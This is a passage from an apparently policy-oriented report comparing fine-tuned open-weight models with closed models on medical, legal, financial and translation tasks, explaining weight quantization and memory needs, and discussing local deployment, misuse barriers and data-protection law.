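In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026), Zhang, Guo and Gong fine-tuned eight open-weight models with one to eight billion weights each. They used 60% of 2,083 emergency cases for training and 20% for testing. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same test cases, giving it instructions but no examples.

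| Task | Best fine-tuned model | Before fine-tuning | After | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact triage level | Qwen3-4B | 48.1% | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Triage level, allowing one step too urgent | Qwen3-4B | 50.3% | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Choice of specialists | Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Diagnosis | Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 68.8% | 74.4% |

Fine-tuning helped on every task, but the comparison with Claude is closer than the first row suggests. The lead over Claude in exact triage is about 14 patients out of some 420, and chance could move either score by a couple of points. Claude did better when the scoring also accepted a level one step too urgent, which is the safer mistake. Of the 33 patients who needed immediate lifesaving care, a fine-tuned Mistral model identified eight and Claude none, so a hospital couldn't rely on either.

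The study may also understate what adapters can do. Zhang and colleagues put them only on attention layers and trained them at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters work best at about ten times that rate.

Fine-tuning for a specialised grading task needed far less data. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to score answers to clinical cases as physicians do, using between 2 and 46 cases per task. On difficult cases published in a medical journal, the model's agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92%. GPT-5, the best of three closed models on that task, reached 87%, and physicians agreed with one another 92% of the time. On another task, scored on a 19-point scale, fine-tuning on 93 graded answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. GPT-5 and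 Claude Opus 4.6 each reached about half that level, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% without fine-tuning.

In law, the clearest gain was lower cost. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested a contract-reading model that their employer, the legal software company Onit, had fine-tuned with LoRA on 89,517 labels. It had to extract 26 kinds of information, such as payment terms, from 24 contracts. They measured F1, which combines the share of extracted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers found. Onit's model scored 0.842, compared with 0.820 for the best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small for 24 contracts, and they didn't test whether chance could explain it. But when Onit's model processed the contracts as a batch, it cost 78% to 97% less to run than the closed models.

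Training can be cheap too. *ImmigrationQA* (2026) reports spending $29 on computing to build a question-answering model for US immigration law. Of that, $18 paid for Claude to write about 17,000 practice questions and answers, and $10 for about two hours of training. The total leaves out the researchers' time, which surely cost much more.

The gains from fine-tuning in finance depend heavily on how broad the task is. *FinDialogLens* (2026) describes a system that extracts prices and outcomes from traders' chatroom messages. All four of its fine-tuned open-weight models beat a prompted GPT-4o, and the gains levelled off after about 1,000 examples. One of the four, with three billion weights, got the outcome right 92.8% of the time. On *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), a broad test of financial work, GPT-5 scored highest, at 61.5%. The best open-weight model was a general one, at 53.3%, and the models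 fine-tuned for finance did worse. The paper attributes their lower scores to training data that came mostly from public datasets and covered too few kinds of business.

In medicine, too, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% on *LiveMedBench* (2026), well ahead of the best specialised medical model. Training a model for a whole profession seems to help much less than training it for one task that an organisation does every day.

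For languages with little text online, the amount of data made a big difference. Merx, Thieberger and Vylomova (2026), in *The University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission*, fine-tuned NLLB, an open-weight translation model with 3.3 billion weights, for three Pacific languages. One was Tok Pisin, an official language of Papua New Guinea, for which they had over 470,000 sentence pairs, mostly religious. They scored translations with chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. From English into Tok Pisin, their model scored 51.5 on a general test, where Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 51.9, and 47.7 on transcribed speech, where Gemini scored 41.0. Adding about 10,000 sentences of transcribed speech to the training data raised the speech score from 40.8 to 48.7, before a later step lowered it slightly.

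For Efik, a Nigerian language, a fine-tuned model scored lower than a hosted one. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) had only 1,012 sentence pairs. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on all of them and also put 250 examples in each prompt, which gave a chrF++ score of 30.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.5 with just five examples in the prompt.

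Several of the successes with fine-tuned models depended on closed models. A closed frontier model generated Onit's training labels, Gemini translated some 6,000 of the Tok Pisin training sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the reference answers for specialist referrals in the emergency study. The fine-tuned models were therefore partly trained to imitate the closed models they competed with. An organisation that wants to do the same may need a closed provider's permission, since providers object to some kinds of distillation.

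### Getting the same gain without the weights

In most of these comparisons, the closed model got only instructions, while the open-weight model was fine-tuned on hundreds or thousands of examples, so they don't fairly test whether anyone needs the weights. Buckley and colleagues tried improving the prompts, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On one task, adding five graded examples cut agreement with physicians from 76% to 67%. But they tried this only on the open-weight Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5 might have improved with the same changes.

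A closed model given a few examples can still score lower than a fine-tuned open one. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6, given five examples, scored 3.7 and 3.3 points lower on two classification tasks than a fine-tuned Llama model with three billion weights.

In the most careful test, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the models in 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each possible answer to a question and is available only through an online service. Most of the papers had trained a specialised model to sort, score or rank text. Given only instructions, Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. Among the 38 test sets where the original method had learned from the paper's own labelled data, Jev matched or beat it on only 4.

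Jev most often fell short because a label covered more than its name suggested. In one hate speech dataset, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, and Jev took the phrase literally. Many organisations have unwritten rules like this, so their own examples can be more useful than a general model's knowledge.

Šuppa and Kopčan then gave each approach 500 labelled examples, plus some more for checking, on 13 tasks. For Jev, a program rewrote the questions and fitted a small statistical model to the answers. This closed a median of 72% of the gap to the original method, at a median cost of $1.66 per search. Fine-tuning the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA closed 97%, so a user without weights could get most of the gain from fine-tuning, but not all of it. The experiment covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so it provides little evidence about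 tasks such as writing a discharge letter.

Another alternative is retrieval, which finds relevant documents or examples for each request and adds them to the prompt. It works with both open and closed models. For Efik, an unmodified Gemma with 25 retrieved examples scored 28.4, slightly above the fine-tuned version without examples, which scored 27.3. The two methods also work together, though in that study fine-tuning added less as the number of examples grew.

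*A Role-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for Financial Education Question Answering with LLMs* (2025) found much the same in finance. GPT-4o-mini scored 69.9% with a procedure that retrieved evidence and had the model criticise its own draft. FinGPT, an open-weight model fine-tuned for finance, scored 65.2% on its own and 72.9% with the same procedure. Retrieval is also easier to update when facts change, because a firm can replace a document without retraining the model.

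Some providers will fine-tune a closed model for a customer. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's service with QLoRA on Llama for grading students' short answers. With a small dataset, which is often all an organisation has, fine-tuning OpenAI's models gave better results than prompting them, while Llama hardly improved. An eight-billion-weight Llama did improve dramatically when trained with a large amount of additional cheap synthetic data.

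Hosted fine-tuning services offer less control than downloaded weights. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) reports that OpenAI's service had few settings and didn't let users choose a learning rate directly. Its documentation didn't explain how the fine-tuning worked, so the researchers had to assume that it used LoRA. These limits would matter to a researcher comparing training methods, but might not matter to a school that just wants a better grader.

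### What only weights allow

Someone with the weights can use any training method and change any part of the model. Merx and colleagues added new tokens to NLLB for two of their languages and for missing punctuation, such as curly quotation marks. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) used QLoRA on open-weight models but couldn't apply it to GPT-4 or Gemini, because QLoRA requires access to the weights.

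Weights also let researchers study what happens inside a model. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) tested whether models could recognise passages with a similar rhetorical structure. Small Llama models scored 0.17 to 0.18 out of 1 when asked directly, but 0.93 when researchers read the answer from the models' internal numbers, a technique called probing. The models contained relevant information that their answers didn't reveal. For someone who only wants the task done, though, GPT-5.2 scored 0.90 when asked directly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists this kind of research among the main benefits of openness, along with letting others check a developer's claims.

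A fixed model version matters most when people need to compare results over time. If physicians use a model to grade medical AI systems, a change in the grader could be mistaken for a change in the systems. Closed providers can offer dated versions, such as the one Šuppa and Kopčan used, but the provider decides how long each version stays available.

Finally, the organisation can keep, share or sell the fine-tuned model, within the terms of the original licence. Buckley and colleagues published their grader so that other hospitals could retrain it on their own physicians' scores. With a closed service, the fine-tuned model normally stays on the provider's computers, and the customer can lose it if the provider withdraws the base model. An organisation that owns its model is also responsible for it, including for checking whether fine-tuning has weakened its safeguards.

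### The comparison still missing

Several hospitals and firms could test how much the weights add by each giving the same labelled examples to three systems: an open-weight model for fine-tuning, a current closed model with retrieval and automatically improved prompts, and the closed provider's own fine-tuning service. They would then compare accuracy on new cases and the cost of both staff time and computing. If the closed options came within a point or two at a similar cost, accuracy would no longer be much of a reason to publish weights, and the main reasons left would be control and research. If fine-tuned open-weight models kept a clear lead as new closed models came out, the open letter's argument about adaptation would be much stronger.

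The test should also include a near-frontier model such as Kimi K3. The fine-tuned models that did well here mostly had between 3 and 32 billion weights, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. If a developer withheld only its most capable model, users would keep nearly all of these demonstrated gains, unless fine-tuning the larger model worked much better.

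## How much capability fits on affordable hardware

At about four bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. Most of the fine-tuned models that did well on hospital, legal and financial tasks are that size or smaller. Kimi K3 is far too large for one card, and running it at a useful speed takes a server with eight of Nvidia's biggest chips. How much this limits a small hospital or a criminal depends on what models lose when compressed and how soon small models can match today's large ones.

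### Rounding weights to four bits

To quantize a model, a program splits its weights into small blocks and rounds each block separately. For example, a block might contain the four weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. A signed four-bit integer can be anything from −8 to 7, so the program picks a scale of 0.1, which puts the largest weight at 7. It divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest integer, and stores the integers along with the scale. When the model runs, the computer multiplies each integer by 0.1 to get an approximate weight back.

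| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

No weight changes by more than half the scale, or 0.05, but the smallest becomes zero. If each of the four weights were multiplied by an input of 1, the total would fall from 0.55 to 0.50. Large models still perform fairly well, partly because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

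One unusually large weight does much more damage. If the block also contained a 7.0, the scale would have to rise to 1.0, and −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 would all round to zero. To limit this, programs use small blocks, often of 16 to 128 weights, each with its own scale. Many also store an offset, so that the sixteen levels run from the block's smallest weight to its largest. In the example without the 7.0, this would narrow the gap between levels from 0.1 to about 0.067.

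### Better rounding and better formats

Rounding every weight to its nearest level doesn't account for how the weights work together. A method called GPTQ runs sample text through the model and, after rounding each weight, adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to make up for the error. Suppose two weights, 0.12 and 0.14, always receive the same input. Plain rounding turns both into 0.1, for a total of 0.2 instead of 0.26. GPTQ rounds 0.12 to 0.1, adds the missing 0.02 to the other weight, and rounds the resulting 0.16 to 0.2. The total is then 0.3, which reduces the error from 0.06 to 0.04.

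AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, uses sample text to find the weights that multiply the largest inputs, where rounding errors do the most harm. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match. In the block above, multiplying 0.04 by four gives 0.16, which rounds to 0.2. Dividing by four then gives 0.05, much closer to 0.04 than the zero produced by rounding without scaling.

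Researchers disagree about whether AWQ or GPTQ is better. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, compared them at four bits on Llama 3.1 models. AWQ led by less than half a point on academic tests, but GPTQ led on chat and programming tasks, by 2.9 points for the 8-billion-weight model and 0.8 for the 70-billion-weight model. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, recommended AWQ for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Kurtić and colleagues attributed some earlier results favouring AWQ to badly tuned GPTQ, so the settings and the sample text may matter more than the choice of method.

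GGUF is a file format that stores a model's weights and settings in one file for llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on ordinary computers. People can round, or quantize, the weights in many ways. One common scheme, Q4_K, groups 256 weights into eight blocks of 32, gives each block a scale and an offset, and then quantizes the scales and offsets too, as *QATFactory* (2026) explains. This uses 4.5 bits per weight in total. Files labelled Q4_K_M keep some of the more sensitive parts at higher precision.

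MXFP4, the format of Kimi K3's weights, uses four-bit floating-point numbers instead of integers. Apart from the sign, these can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so the levels are closer together near zero than for large weights. Each block of 32 weights shares an eight-bit scale, so the format takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. The scale must be a power of two. With a scale of 0.125, the four example weights become 0.75, −0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. The smallest weight isn't rounded to zero this time, but the two largest have bigger errors. Nvidia's NVFP4 format shares each scale among only 16 weights and takes 4.5 bits per weight. *QATFactory* notes that MXFP4's larger blocks and coarser scales can make it harder to preserve quality.

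In quantization-aware training, the training program runs the model with rounded weights but adjusts an unrounded copy, so the model gradually learns to work well after rounding. This takes far more computing than GPTQ or AWQ, which anyone can apply to a finished model. Moonshot used quantization-aware training for K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Because K3 is already in a four-bit format, converting it to a different one saves no space, as a commenter on Hugging Face pointed out to someone who expected to run it in 640 gigabytes.

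### How much memory a model needs

The memory for a model's weights, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8.

| Model | Total weights | At 16 bits | At 4.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical mid-sized model | 32 billion | 64 GB | 17 GB |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 170 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | about 1.5 TB |

Quantized model files are usually somewhat larger than the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight, because developers keep some parts at higher precision. At 4.25 bits each, the 27 billion weights of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B should take about 14 gigabytes, but Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives a size of around 17 gigabytes for a four-bit version.

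A running model also needs memory for its context, the text it has read and written so far. For every token, each layer keeps two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that the computer doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Take a model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits (two bytes) per number. Each token then takes

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes.

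At 32,768 tokens, or very roughly 25,000 English words, the stored keys and values take up 8.6 gigabytes. With 17 gigabytes of weights, that is too much for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory but fits on one with 32. People can quantize the keys and values too, and Liu and colleagues found that a good four-bit method lost little accuracy. Newer designs save more memory. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

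Fitting the context into memory doesn't guarantee usable speed. Tom's Hardware gave Qwen3.8-27B its full context of about 262,000 tokens on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, and waited roughly 30 minutes for the first token. The reviewers suspected a fault in llama.cpp and tried other software, but anyone who buys the card to process long documents could face similar delays.

GLM-5.3 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model like K3, so all 320 billion weights have to fit in memory, but it uses only 18 billion of them for each token, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash*. At 4.25 bits per weight, the computer has to read about 9.6 gigabytes to generate a token, compared with 17 gigabytes for an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. On a machine with enough memory to hold it, GLM-5.3 Flash could therefore generate text faster than a model a tenth of its size.

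The speed of reading weights from memory normally limits how fast a model generates text. For example, Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?* reports that Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, generated 38 tokens a second with an ordinary model of 8 billion weights and 4.4 with one of 70 billion. Engadget suggests that five to ten tokens a second is enough to keep up with most readers.

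### What compression costs in accuracy

Large models lose less accuracy to quantization than small ones. Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models and found almost no loss with an eight-bit floating-point format. At four bits, on the harder of two sets of academic tests, the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights kept 96.1%, 97.4% and 98.9% of their original scores. The pattern extends to smaller models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which used four-bit GGUF files, a model with 32 billion weights lost nothing, one with 7 billion lost 2.1 points, and those with 3.7 and 0.9 billion lost 6.9 and 5.3 points.

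When memory is limited, a large model at four bits per weight is usually a better choice than a small one at sixteen. Seventeen gigabytes can hold 32 billion weights at 4.25 bits each, but only 8.5 billion at sixteen. Liu and colleagues found that larger quantized models gave a better trade-off between accuracy and speed than smaller unquantized ones.

Averages can hide larger losses on difficult work. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large Korean model that needs at least 646 gigabytes of memory at eight bits and 370 in NVFP4, a four-bit format. The four-bit version kept 99% of the average score but lost about 2.5 points on each of two mathematics tests. Liu and colleagues found that losses on hard competition problems were up to four times as large as those on school mathematics. Quantizing to four bits was nearly harmless for most of their models, but three bits was much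 worse. It cut the average score of their smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, from 48.7 to 38.1 even with the better quantization method.

Some of these failures happen because the model reasons for too long. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52% of failures, the quantized model reached the right answer in its working and then abandoned it. Quantization made words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" more likely at points where the model was already uncertain. This suggests people could recover some of the lost accuracy without more bits, for example by getting the model to stop sooner.

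Long documents seem to add only a little to the loss at four bits. RULER tests whether models can find and combine information in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Kurtić and colleagues found that scores on it fell from 82.8 to 81.1 for the 8-billion-weight model and from 83.3 to 82.2 for the 70-billion-weight model. They lacked the resources to run the test on the largest model.

Quantization can harm agents, which use tools over many steps, without much change in their final scores. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), four-bit agents scored about the same as the originals on a customer-service style test, but 38.3% of their tool calls named a tool they didn't have, up from 19.5%. The test allowed ten failed calls per task, and the agents usually recovered. The original model had also made up nearly all of the same names, so quantization mostly amplified an existing fault. A business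 whose software stops at the first error would notice a much bigger difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of four-bit coding agents, likewise found that the final score can hold steady while the agents' tool use and types of failure change.

The results for smaller differences in precision are inconsistent. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) found that, depending on the prompt, a Qwen model did anywhere from 35 points better at eight bits to 50 points better at four. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool use in Polish and found that a 7-billion-weight model did about equally well from eight bits down to three, but its performance collapsed at two. Letting the same model retry a malformed step raised its success rate at eight bits from 44.8% to 56.7%, so for a model like that, the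 surrounding software matters more than precision above three bits.

The most encouraging result for small machines is from *NariQ* (Kim, November 2026). Earlier versions of Qwen3.8-27B quantized to three bits or fewer solved at most 72% as many long programming tasks as the original. Kim suspected that quantization programs were preserving the wrong things, because they usually choose how to round using short pieces of web text. He recorded the original model working as a programming agent and tried to preserve its choices for the tokens it wrote, ignoring how well it predicted the files and tool results it only read. He also gave more bits to the parts of the model where errors did the most harm.

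| Bits per weight | File size | Programming tasks solved, of 113 | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 GB | 44 | 97.7% |
| 3.0 | 10.1 GB | 47 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 | 8.4 GB | 46 | 96.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.8 GB | 33 | 86.0% |

Compression surely didn't make the models better at programming. Kim gave each version one attempt per task, and the margins of error are wide enough that a real loss of about five points on the programming benchmark is possible. He also tested only one model, using sample text drawn partly from programming, so results may be worse for other models and other kinds of work. Still, a capable agent's weights can now fit in less than nine gigabytes. Long tasks need considerably more memory for context, which Kim still has to compress to fit them on a 16-gigabyte card. None of these tests measured whether quantization changes how a model responds to harmful requests.

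### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models able to run on one gaming card matched the best models available anywhere 6 to 12 months earlier. It assumed that models used about four bits per weight. This limited them to 28 billion weights on the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the 32-gigabyte RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500.

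The lag was 7.4 months on graduate-level science questions, 7.3 on a broad knowledge test and 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score that included both tests. On LM Arena, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one, it was 12.4 months. Epoch warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that warning, though votes have their own biases and the gap there was also closing.

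Epoch assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens in one answer, which Epoch estimates would more than double the memory needed for context and leave less for weights. Epoch also excluded models that overflow from the graphics card into ordinary memory, which is slower but often works. This exclusion may understate what the hardware can run.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer estimate of the lag for consumer hardware, but scores on the Artificial Analysis index allow a rough one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, so the best closed models reached this level around early March. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives that model, which Alibaba released in August, a score of 52. The lag would then be about five or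 six months, slightly shorter than in 2025. This estimate is approximate because Artificial Analysis revised the index between the two measurements, and GLM-5.2 scored 53 by August.

The same model looks much weaker on DeepSWE, the set of long programming tasks that Kim used, where it solved 44 tasks, or 39%. Moonshot's comparison table gives 46.2% for GLM-5.2, which is level with Qwen3.8-27B on the combined index, and 73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used different agent software, so the exact gaps aren't reliable. But given Epoch's caveat, a small model that matches GLM-5.2 on an index of mostly shorter tests would be expected to fall behind it on tasks that take most of an hour.

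Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast in mid-2026 that a 32-gigabyte card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and called the forecast conservative. He runs a company that sells local AI systems, so he has a reason to be optimistic. Qwen3.8-27B matched GLM-5.2 on the index within months, but it hasn't yet done so on DeepSWE.

### Cheap, private and offline use

A graphics card that can run Qwen3.8-27B can also run nearly all the small fine-tuned models that competed with closed ones on narrow tasks. An organisation can often fine-tune such models on similar hardware using QLoRA. A small clinic could therefore build a triage model without renting a data centre or sending any records off-site.

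Local AI isn't necessarily cheap for one person. A DGX Spark costs $4,699 and a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $240 a year, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'*. At those prices, the machine would take almost 20 years to pay for itself, not counting electricity, and it would run less capable models. It is better value when many people share it or when it runs all day. Kim's 2.5-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B generated 99 tokens a second on one workstation card, which is more than 8 million a day. That would be enough for about 8,000 discharge summaries of 1,000 tokens each, with no charge per token, though a hospital would still have to pay people to check them.

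Privacy and independence from the internet are easier to demonstrate. In *We installed Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter qwen3.5-9b AI on a USB hard drive*, Buntz (2026) had a chatbot working on a MacBook within minutes, with no account or cloud service. It was very slow because the weights were on an external drive, but a model like this can work on a ship, in a rural clinic with a poor connection or on a network that an organisation keeps offline. The hardware is also widespread. NVIDIA counts more than 150 million of its graphics processors in personal computers and workstations, although many surely have too little memory for a 27-billion-weight model.

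A fraudster gets the same speed and privacy. The workstation card that writes 8,000 discharge summaries a day could instead write 80,000 scam messages of 100 tokens each, and no provider would see them. It could also process a stolen email archive without the thief uploading any of it.

More capable models are also getting cheaper to run. A September 2026 post on the blog jyn.dev estimates that GLM-5.3 Flash needs roughly $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware, and cites a test in which it generated about 20 tokens a second using a $6,000 graphics card. An Apple desktop with 256 gigabytes of memory, which starts at about $9,500, can hold all 170 gigabytes of the model's weights. The author worries that an ordinary person with savings can now afford to run a capable hacking model. The cost estimate is plausible, but the hacking scores in the post are for the larger GLM-5.3, and the author assumes that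 Flash does about as well.

### Model size as a barrier to misuse

Kimi K3 needs nearly nine times as much memory as GLM-5.3 Flash, which might seem to keep it out of reach of most criminals. Engadget writes that even the most powerful PCs will "barely scratch the surface" of what frontier models need. Further quantization wouldn't change that soon. K3 would still take up 875 gigabytes at 2.5 bits per weight and 700 at two bits. Qwen3.8-27B solved a quarter fewer programming tasks when quantized to two bits. A larger model might lose less, but K3's weights have already been rounded once.

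Some people run models that don't fit in memory by leaving most of the model on disk and loading experts as needed. Geeky Gadgets' *How the DwarfStar Project Fits 284-Billion Parameter AI on Your Laptop* describes software that does this with DeepSeek V4 Flash and stores the less critical weights at two bits. t3n's *KI-Schwergewicht auf dem Laptop* (2026) reports that a developer ran the much larger GLM-5.2 on an ordinary laptop as a proof of concept.

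These demonstrations show that size doesn't rule out private use, but speed still matters a lot. K3's 104 billion active weights take up 55 gigabytes at 4.25 bits, and a fast laptop drive reads perhaps 7 gigabytes a second. If every active weight had to come from the drive, each token would take about eight seconds, a 500-token answer more than an hour, and an agent's 100,000-token task about nine days. Keeping the most commonly used weights in memory would shorten these times. Even so, the wait would probably be too long for someone running an automated hacking campaign, though acceptable for someone with a few questions.

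Renting by the hour is the easier way to avoid buying equipment that Vast.ai calls "cost-prohibitive for many teams". Vast.ai's *Kimi K3* states that one server with eight B300 chips can run the model. Vast.ai offers to rent out that kind of hardware, so it has an interest in making this sound practical, but Dell lists a B300 server for K3 too. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, probably because that is what it takes to serve many users efficiently.

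Using a hosting company is easier still. For *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* in August 2026, Agarwal (2026) sent requests to K3's official weights through a host called Together, and so didn't need a server or the skill to run one. There was no provider filter, but the model still refused 86.5% of the unsafe requests in one test because of its training.

A company that hosts a model can see the requests a criminal sends to it. A company that only rents out servers usually can't, but it can close the customer's account if someone reports a crime. The size of the largest models therefore reduces harm mostly by pushing misuse towards companies that could notice it, and much less by making misuse impossible. This only helps if those companies check who their customers are and respond to complaints. A well-funded criminal group or a government can avoid them by buying its own servers.

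The barrier also blocks honest users, including hospitals that want to keep records on their own machines, and it weakens over time. Osman describes research on 51 open models which found that the number of weights needed for a given level of ability halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model with 32 billion weights would match the 2.8-trillion-weight K3 after about six and a half halvings, or 23 months. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, so that would be mid-2028. This estimate is a rough guide at best, because the research used older tests and models without the later training that makes agents useful. Epoch's lag of 6 to 12 months would suggest mid-2027, since K3 was close to the frontier at release. If a rule restricted only models above a certain number of weights, regulators would have to lower the limit several times a year to keep covering the same abilities.

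## Whether keeping data in-house requires holding the weights

A hospital rarely has to hold a model's weights to obey data protection law. European and American law both let it send patient records to an outside company with the right contracts and safeguards. Many hospitals keep the records inside anyway, because their own policies are stricter than the law or because their record systems run on closed networks. For them an open-weight model is usually the practical choice, although some closed models can also run on site. Google, for example, has offered its closed Gemini models for customers' own data centres since 2025.

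### Four reasons to keep data in-house

People who want to keep data in-house may want it to stay in a particular country, out of reach of foreign courts, or unreadable to outsiders. They may also want a service that nobody else can switch off. An arrangement can meet one of these needs but not another.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with location mainly by limiting transfers outside the European Economic Area. It doesn't require a German hospital to keep its records in Germany, let alone in its own building. The hospital does need a ground for sending them outside the area. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists three kinds: an official finding that the destination protects personal data adequately (Article 45), safeguards such as standard contractual clauses (Article 46), and exceptions for specific situations (Article 49).

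The European Commission made such a finding for the United States in 2023, covering companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The Court of Justice had already struck down two earlier frameworks. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that this third framework survived its first court challenge in September 2025, and that the French politician Philippe Latombe appealed the next month. His appeal, published on EUR-Lex, asks the court to annul the Commission's finding. If a court annulled it, hospitals that relied on the framework would need another ground for their transfers.

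Storing data in Europe doesn't protect it from American courts if an American company holds it. Section 2713 of *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, which the CLOUD Act added in 2018, covers providers of communication and remote computing services. When another part of the law requires them to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", they must do so even if the data is outside the United States.

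Under Article 48 of the EU's GDPR, a foreign order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article leaves other grounds for transfer open, so it isn't a complete bar. The European Data Protection Board finalised guidelines on it in June 2025. The law firm Taylor Wessing advises referring a foreign authority without such an agreement to the competent national authorities. American law could still require an American cloud company to hand over European customers' data when European law forbids it. A German hospital with its own server has no American provider to receive such an order, though German courts can still demand its records.

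Neither the US HIPAA privacy rule nor the GDPR requires a hospital to own the computers that process its patient data. HIPAA (45 CFR 164.502(e)) lets a hospital share patient information with a company that works for it and signs a contract to protect the information. The GDPR gives health data extra protection under Article 9, and Article 28 requires a contract with any company that processes the data on the hospital's behalf. But a contract doesn't physically stop the company's staff, or someone who breaks into its systems, from reading the data.

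None of these laws guarantees that a service will continue. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that downloaded weights protect against a cut-off. Customers can get some of this protection without their own server, because if one host drops an open-weight model, they can rent the same model from another.

### How one server answers many people

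Reading the weights from memory is usually the slow part of generating a token. If sixteen people are waiting, a server can batch their requests, reading each weight once to generate the next token of all sixteen answers. Modern serving programs use continuous batching, starting the next request as soon as any answer finishes instead of waiting for the whole group.

Enda, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents*, measured the effect of handling several requests together on a server at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. The server runs Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot with about a trillion weights. A single user got 80 tokens a second. With sixteen simultaneous requests, the server produced 652 tokens a second in total, or about 41 for each request. Total output rose about eightfold while each answer slowed by about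 half, though the prompts in the two tests differed somewhat. Part of the reason output didn't rise sixteenfold is probably that different requests use different experts, so the chips have to read more weights.

The hospital also uses speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This raised total output from 231 to 544 tokens a second with four requests, and from 652 to 908 with sixteen. The benefit shrinks under load because busy chips have less spare capacity to check the predictions.

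All requests share the memory left over once the weights are loaded. At Hokkaido, that memory can hold 695,195 tokens of context. A single request may use up to 262,144 tokens, so only two of that length fit at once, while sixteen requests could have about 43,000 tokens each. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang allocate memory in small blocks as each conversation grows, because reserving the maximum for every request would waste most of the space. They can also keep a single copy of text that many requests share, such as the hospital's standing instructions.

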